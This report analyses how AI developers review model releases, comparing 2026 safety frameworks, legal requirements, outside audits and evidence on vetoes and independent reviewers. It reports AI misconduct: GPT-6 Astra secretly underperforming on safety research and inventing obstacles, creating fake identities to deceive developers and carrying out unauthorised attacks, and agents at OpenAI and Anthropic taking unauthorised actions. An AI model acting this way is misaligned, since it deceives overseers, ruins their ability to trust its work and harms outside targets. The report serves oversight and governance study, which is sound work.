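GPT-6 Astra passed its review in September. At launch, OpenAI described it as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own coding work, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists outside alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

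Two months later the company reported a problem that the review had not caught. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and make up obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. Researchers tested this by giving the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make models more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap.

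Astra did worse on tasks it had ethical doubts about, such as teaching another model to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. But Astra appeared to be trying, so a researcher might have concluded that a safety method doesn't work when the model had not done the job properly. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this.

The company had suspected before launch that it might miss something of this kind. It said that Astra's written reasoning, which the company's monitors check, had become less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also admitted in Astra's system card that staff probably wouldn't notice if the model deliberately underperformed. The newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already sabotaging safety tasks it disliked.

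The 2026 decision resembles the one about GPT-4o. Both times the scores looked good, someone inside the company had a suspicion, and the review had no test that could confirm it. In 2026, though, OpenAI published the weakness on launch day, which gave outsiders fair warning, but it still released the model despite knowing about the weakness.

A perfect score can also mislead. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as roughly

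3 ÷ *n*

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure might still fail up to 1% of the time, or up to 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for a model that can often distinguish the two.

On 28 September, the day GPT-6.1 was cancelled, the AI Security Institute reported more problems that it had found in simulations. GPT-6 Astra, which by then had been on sale for more than three weeks, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the team responsible for such tests, said it also attacked targets it had described as real.

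OpenAI withheld one model because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, while GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market with faults that the company's review had missed or underrated. Comparing each model with the previous one is convenient, but it works as a safety standard only if the previous one was safe.

### Should the company decide?

Some critics agree with the GPT-6.1 decision but think the wrong people made it. Jackson calls it negligent and naive to let a private company judge whether its own product is safe enough for the public. He distrusts OpenAI in particular because its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and because the company apparently took weeks to tell officials that the agents had accessed Australian government medical data.

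Academics who commented through the Science Media Centre made similar points. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford was glad that OpenAI had stopped but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for enforceable government rules. Baronchelli found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

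The comparison with cars is useful up to a point. Engineers agree on how to test brakes, and a regulator can repeat the test. But AI developers write many of the tests for deception in their own models, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A regulator would have the same problem, with less access to the model and fewer people who understand it. The government's own process is not very open either, since it had not published the details of its voluntary reviews when Axios described them.

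Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, viewed the company's August pause more favourably. She said it could guide others if developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Freedman thought the length of any pause would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from the inside.

Jackson's best argument is that Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were behind OpenAI and had more to gain from a risky launch. If one of their models got the same test results as GPT-6.1 Astra and the company released it anyway, the public might find out only if the company published the results or somebody told a journalist.

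## What the written safety frameworks of AI developers commit them to

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted in line with a promise it had published sixteen months earlier. Developers make many such promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit fairly firmly to testing their models, assessing the risks and naming who decides, but much less firmly to holding a model back. All three also leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less.

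### Who decides

The table compares the rules in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. All three tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | One of four thresholds, covering weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A "Critical Capability Level", with tests for early signs |
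| Who recommends | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the case that the model is safe |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone they designate | The Launch Review forum |
| Who else can intervene | The board and a trust, whose approval is necessary in one situation | The board | Presumably Google's senior management |

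OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI made an announcement, but not its judgement about overall risk, which it would make while losing customers to the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt some protections only if other developers did too.

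Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has the most detailed rules on competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a competitor merely has one better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

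These rules don't require a delay in arguably the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In version 3.4, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. It was always free to do that, so the addition commits it to little more than before.

### Anthropic's procedure

Suppose Anthropic's rules applied to Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, which gives beginners real help with dangerous biology. Larch would cross the lowest of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company would have to protect it at least as well as it protects its existing models, with filters, access controls and continual attempts to break the safeguards.

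Staff would also assess Larch in a risk report, which explains the dangers of Anthropic's models and why their benefits justify the remaining risk. The company publishes these reports every three to six months rather than at each launch, so Larch might go on sale before the report that covers it. If Larch was significantly more capable than earlier models, the company would publish a separate analysis of its risks.

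At Anthropic, staff draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. On paper the officer has binding authority, because the job includes approving decisions to develop or release models. But Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two disagree, and the chief executive presumably has more power.

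The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This exception is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify many risky decisions.

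Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. The Trust can now request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But in version 3.0 Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report, while in version 3.4 it promises only to seek comprehensive internal feedback, all of which could come from employees who worked on the model.

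At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation if they do. The technology worker who quit because he expected to have to stop a launch had no such protection. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Anthropic says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

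### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic built its first policy, from September 2023, around if-then commitments. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a more capable model would need a higher level. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

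The best evidence that these commitments changed anything comes from the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. They are meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous content. Other measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own standard.

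Anthropic published a description of its planned safeguards, including real-time classifiers, in October 2024, before the event, so it did not make up this account afterwards. But the policy was already in force, so the plan doesn't show what the company would have done without one. Some other developers have also introduced classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a sign of its influence, but perhaps any company with a model that good at biology would want a filter.

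Anthropic also says that it applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. This makes the claim more believable, because a company looking for an excuse to do nothing would have used that doubt.

However, Anthropic also changed its standard in the same month. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, revised a footnote on security. Previously, the only insiders the company didn't have to guard against under the ASL-3 standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Whatever its practical importance, it made the standard easier to meet in the month when the company had to meet it.

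This outcome counts as an added safeguard on the outcome scale. The commitment probably contributed to it, because staff had a requirement to work towards long before any particular launch.

### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that description. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards but turned stronger ones, such as security against theft by most governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

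To compensate, the company introduced the risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It promised to report openly whether it met the goals and to try not to weaken a goal just because it was going to miss it.

Anthropic made the change partly because thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models.

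Another reason was that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. A declaration could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, and the company did most of the testing itself. Two weeks before it published version 3.0, for instance, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and nothing suggests that the determination was dishonest,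 but incentives have the most influence when a judgement is close and subjective.

This reason supports a change, but not necessarily the one Anthropic made. If the problem is that a company judges its own models, the company could let someone else judge them instead of removing the consequences. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but it doubts that any well-established organisation can do this yet.

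Its main reason was competition. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Whether a lone pause would increase total risk depends on how customers and rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one have 50 customers each, and each customer creates 1 unit of risk with the careful developer and 3 with the careless one, for a total of 200. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers switch to the rival, the total rises to 300. But if the pause also alarms the public so much that the rival has to adopt the same safeguards, the total falls to 100.

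Anthropic expects something closer to the 300. Williams and Freund think a pause could have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted collective action. There is little evidence on this because no leading developer had paused long enough to find out.

### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post that Williams and Freund discuss. He acknowledged that moving away from the implied pause was the biggest change. But he said that the ASL-3 safeguards had already taken a great deal of effort and that the highest levels of security were not achievable, and he did not expect sufficient regulation.

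Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning the promise that had set it apart, which PC Gamer called the company's "defining safety promise". Some people said Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, and they trusted its other commitments less as a result.

The wording supports Anthropic more than its critics might expect. The first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a race against a reckless actor who was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this considerably by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise to pause had therefore depended on what competitors did for more than a year before the company dropped it.

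But this exception was in a footnote, while the commitment was at the front of the document. Williams and Freund say that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The critics therefore have a strong case that Anthropic benefited from a misleading impression, but a weaker case that it broke an unconditional promise.

Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, disliked the update at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic was already unlikely to pause, and preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, especially because they cover some models that only staff use.

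Williams and Freund still worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a report that admits the danger will attract less attention than a broken commitment would. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and some may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made firm promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models.

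### A threshold reached in November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic decided that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy, the company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress is, or is expected to be, at least twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

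Anthropic explains a doubling with an example. Suppose that developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, which gives 9 times the effective scale. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one:

9² = 81 times the effective scale

If progress speeds up by a factor of *a*, the annual growth in this example becomes 9^*a*.

In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to a factor below 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the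 private figures. In the example, that would be about 76 times the effective scale instead of 81. Such a small gap could easily be measurement error, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had reached the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the first covers the company's research as a whole and the second covers a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

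When declaring a threshold did not require a pause, Anthropic declared one early, before it had observed the doubling in its current models. This supports one part of the case for version 3.0. Anthropic may have had another motive, since companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

The declaration required little that was new. Once it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on security, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Most of these were already goals on its roadmap. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and would have required this for a less advanced model. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry do something similar.

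On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

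The policy did not require a delay, so the threshold may not have caused it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said that no incident had triggered it. Anthropic also faced other pressures. Several prominent safety researchers had recently left, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The delay may have done Anthropic little financial harm, since its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement.

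Anthropic warns against pausing unilaterally but has done so twice in a few months, though only for weeks at a time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause of several weeks after two incidents came to light in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing it.

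Amodei wants lawmakers to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more Anthropic is willing to do if its competitors have to do the same.

### Outside checks

METR reviewed another part of the August report in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on misaligned models. It supports its conclusion with eight claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, assesses the argument.

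METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

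Open criticism like this from an outside reviewer is useful, but METR published its reviews two to three months after the report, when the models were already in use. Even under Anthropic's formal process, outside reviewers receive a risk report around the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive has approved it. Their comments come too late to affect the decision under review, though they could influence the next one.

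Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

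Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. But the researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company with strong security may have reasons not to describe it.

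Precise public goals are easier to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by the deadline of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties between April and September. This is an achievement if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

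### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but three sets of rules now make some of their contents compulsory or close to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and who is responsible. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation.

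SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. A developer with a strong framework can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If SB 53 had applied to the implied pause, Anthropic could still have dropped the pause by publishing something like version 3.0 and the accompanying explanation.

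New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor leaves out that ban and follows California's law more closely.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a standard of safety. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. They promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that level. But each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so the company or the regulator determines how strict the rule is.

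These laws may not cover the promises that attract the most attention. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking the policy would not automatically break the law.

### What the documents leave out

The published versions of a framework are good evidence of how a company's promises have changed. By comparing them, outsiders could notice the narrower security standard of May 2025 and the missing word "separate" in the rule on internal reviewers. Thresholds and deadlines also give journalists and employees something specific to ask about.

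The documents are much weaker evidence of how a company makes a particular decision. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports why it went ahead, but it doesn't have to include colleagues' objections. Those go to the chief executive, the board and the Trust, but usually not to the public. Readers also can't tell from the policy whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused a launch or been overruled.

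Anthropic can keep breaches of its safety policy private. It promises to update its board every quarter on reports from staff who think the company has broken its own rules. If it confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

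## Which features of a release review are likely to change the outcome

Finding a problem in a model changes the outcome only if somebody reports it, management acts on it and the company keeps the fix in place. A longer checklist helps only with finding problems. The strongest evidence is for paying reviewers independently and spot-checking their work, and it comes from a large randomised experiment on pollution audits. The power to stop a release could matter more, but nobody has tested it by itself.

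### A chain of four steps

Imagine 1,000 serious problems in models that a company plans to release. Reviewers find 70% of them. Staff raise 60% of those with the people in charge, management acts on 30% of what it hears, and half of the resulting changes are still in place a year later. These numbers are invented, but any review has to get through the same steps:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.063

The review makes a lasting difference to 63 of the 1,000 problems. The table shows what happens if the company improves one or two of the steps.

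| Review | Found | Raised | Acted on | Kept | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Better checklist | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Binding authority | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Binding authority and follow-up | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 30% |

Even a perfect checklist would only get the company to 9%, because reviewers already find most of the problems. Getting management to act on more of those problems would help far more, because it ignores most of what it hears.

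If reviewers instead find only 10% of problems, the company should spend its money on better tests first. Detection may be that poor for some faults, such as GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research.

The chain also leaves out deterrence, since a team that drops a bad idea before the review never enters the chain. It treats all problems as equally serious and leaves out the downside of stopping harmless models. It also works only if a company can improve one step without affecting the others, which is doubtful. A better checklist may turn up subtler problems that management is less inclined to act on, and staff may stop raising problems if nobody acts on them.

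### The power to stop a release

A reviewer who can only advise has to persuade somebody who usually wants to launch, whereas a reviewer with binding authority can make the product team justify the launch. OpenAI's handling of adult mode fits this account, since the company kept its plan for about two months after its advisers unanimously opposed it. But nobody has compared similar AI companies with and without a veto. Even the Michigan hospitals that let staff stop a doctor introduced several other measures at the same time, so the effect of that power can't be separated from theirs.

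People who have the power to stop a release may fail to use it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They argue that a company should show that its process for stopping a release has worked, either in a real case or in a test that outsiders watched.

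Advice can also influence decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on some drugs but doesn't have to follow their advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of them. That figure may overstate the panels' influence, because most votes favoured approval and the FDA might have approved those drugs anyway. The negative votes are more informative. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85% of the new drugs that panels supported and 12% of those they opposed.

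The panels may have persuaded the FDA or only predicted its decisions. By late 2022 the FDA had also approved a third of the drugs the panels had opposed, and it rarely asked the panel again. Some of these approvals came years later, when there may have been new evidence.

FDA advisory panels normally vote in public before the agency decides, whereas OpenAI briefed its council in private about a plan it had already announced. The FDA faced heavy criticism when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against a nearly unanimous panel vote. But an agency can avoid such criticism by not convening a panel, and the number of panel meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

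Meta's Oversight Board has both binding and advisory power. Under the rules in the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out its decisions on individual Facebook and Instagram posts but does not have to follow its policy advice. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the board's 326 recommendations, though exploring is a much smaller commitment than implementing. Still, some of the advice has changed the product. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, describes more specific notices for users whose posts Meta removes after a government report.

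Meta gave up control over individual posts, which was a small concession, but kept control over its policies. A major model launch is worth far more to a company than one post, so developers will probably be reluctant to let outsiders block a launch.

### Arguments against a veto

A veto causes delay. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a March 2026 proposal that also covers the release of research materials, would give veto bodies 30 days to approve, modify or refuse the use of an AI system. If most launches are harmless, most of that delay would prevent no harm.

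It makes sense to reserve the veto for severe risks, because reviewers will also stop some harmless launches. Suppose that 5 of 100 planned launches are dangerous, and reviewers stop 4 of those along with 10 of the 95 harmless ones. Although 10 of the 14 launches they stop are harmless, the veto is still worth having if a dangerous launch does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. That is easy to believe of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but not of a photo filter.

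A company has a much stronger reason to choose friendly members for a panel that can block a launch than for one it can ignore. *Dial E* proposes fixed quotas for who sits on a veto body, to keep privileged groups from dominating it. Quotas can broaden a panel's membership, but they do little to keep the panel independent if the company picks the individuals.

Reviewers with a veto may also approve more releases than reviewers who can only advise. Someone willing to write a critical opinion may hesitate to stop a launch that colleagues have worked on for a year, and if the only choices are yes and no, they will often say yes. Bank supervisors have milder options, such as a question, a warning or an order, and they use these far more often than they withdraw a licence. Release reviewers could ask for another test or a short delay. But product teams will take these requests seriously only if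 they believe the reviewers would otherwise block the release.

The most worrying objection to giving reviewers a veto is that teams may tell them less. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related concern. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. They found important gaps, and warned that publishing such criticism might discourage developers from sharing their arguments in future. If published criticism can make developers less open, a veto presumably can too.

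In the chain, a binding veto raised the share of lasting changes from 6% to 17%. If the veto also made staff raise only 30% of the problems they found, instead of 60%, the share would fall to 8%. If they raised fewer than about 22%, the share would be lower than without the veto. Nobody has measured how much a real veto discourages staff from raising problems.

A company can get some of the benefit while leaving the final decision to launch with the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company record the name of anyone who overrides a serious warning and state in advance which body must be told about the override.

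### Reviewing before there is a launch date

Once a company has set a launch date, raising an objection amounts to asking for a delay. The accountability experiments, the flagged conference papers and Stanford's grant reviews all suggest that people respond better to criticism before they have committed themselves.

Deadlines also affect the reviewers. Since a 1992 law, the FDA has had target dates for deciding on new drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before those dates. Among 337 approved drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a severe new safety warning, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

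The estimate for withdrawals is very imprecise, and by a rough calculation anything from 1.5 to 32 would fit the data. Drugs that are hard to review might also take until the deadline whatever the reviewers do, but the comparison group included drugs that took even longer, which were presumably hard to review as well. The data are fairly good evidence that rushing the end of a review lets problems through, although the deadlines may have helped patients overall by getting drugs to them sooner.

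A company could avoid this pressure by setting the launch date only after the review is finished. But one early review isn't enough, because nobody can test Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, for dangerous skills in biology before training it.

Reviewers also need time to understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building keeps getting faster and checking doesn't, the company will start training new models before it has answered its questions about the old ones. These times don't measure safety, because a long review can still be a poor one.

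### Criteria that the company sets in advance

If a company decides beforehand which results would stop a launch, the product team can't easily explain away a bad result. Large heart-drug trials reported far fewer successes after researchers had to register the main outcome they would measure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after promising to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Other things changed in both cases, so the evidence is moderate at best.

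Strict criteria can tempt a company to deny that it has reached a threshold, which was one objection to Anthropic's old policy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how strong such a temptation can be. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. When an independent agency checked, the true levels were typically higher.

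An AI developer could reduce the temptation to dispute test results by making safeguards stricter in small steps, so that less depends on any single result. It could also let someone else decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules move discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger, rather than removing it.

Fixed criteria can also miss a problem, as they did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Reviewers need a way to act on concerns that no test covers.

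### Withholding release until the company shows it is safe

The outcome of a doubtful case often depends on who has to prove what. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers wanted images of the wing to judge the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe. The engineers needed the images to prove the danger, but managers would not get the images without proof. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

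Expert testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were in a similar position, because they had an impression but no test result. If the product team had been required to provide the evidence, the testers' doubt might have been enough to delay the release.

The Columbia disaster is weak evidence for a general rule because investigators knew how the flight had ended. There is also no comparable inquiry into cases where managers dismissed a worry and no harm followed.

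A strict version of the rule would also be impossible to follow, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. The company instead has to make a good enough argument, and a lot depends on who judges it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Among other problems, METR thought the report's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk.

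METR published its review in May, when Opus 4.6 was already in use. If Anthropic had needed to convince METR before launch, the model would have had to wait for a better argument, even though a weak argument doesn't mean that a model is dangerous.

### Independent reviewers with access to the evidence

The audits in Gujarat were unreliable because plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this in a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and a separate agency rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

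| | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary audits that falsely reported a reading as within the limit | 29% |
| Fall in such false reports under the new system | 80% |
| Fall in average pollution at plants under the new system | 0.21 standard deviations |

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The difference therefore came from the arrangement, not from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell, so better reviews changed what factories did.

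This experiment is the best evidence for any of the features, because the researchers used random assignment and measured the pollution itself. But they introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The regulator could also fine or close a factory, and pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Honest reports might have achieved much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

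Release reviewers are in the same position as the old auditors if the developer hires and pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all developers pay into a shared fund run by an independent body. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. This lets evaluators examine much more, but neither company has said who outside it could stop a release.

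Independent reviewers need to see the evidence to be useful. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This shows that such access is practical, at least in a pilot the companies agreed to. Anthropic also shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

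Model evaluations are harder to verify with a spot check than smoke measurements were in Gujarat, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Few people have the skills to evaluate models, and some evaluators may hope to work for the developer.

### Protecting staff who object

Someone on the product team may know about a problem long before any reviewer does. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. A rule like this affects the second step in the chain, where a known problem has to reach the people in charge.

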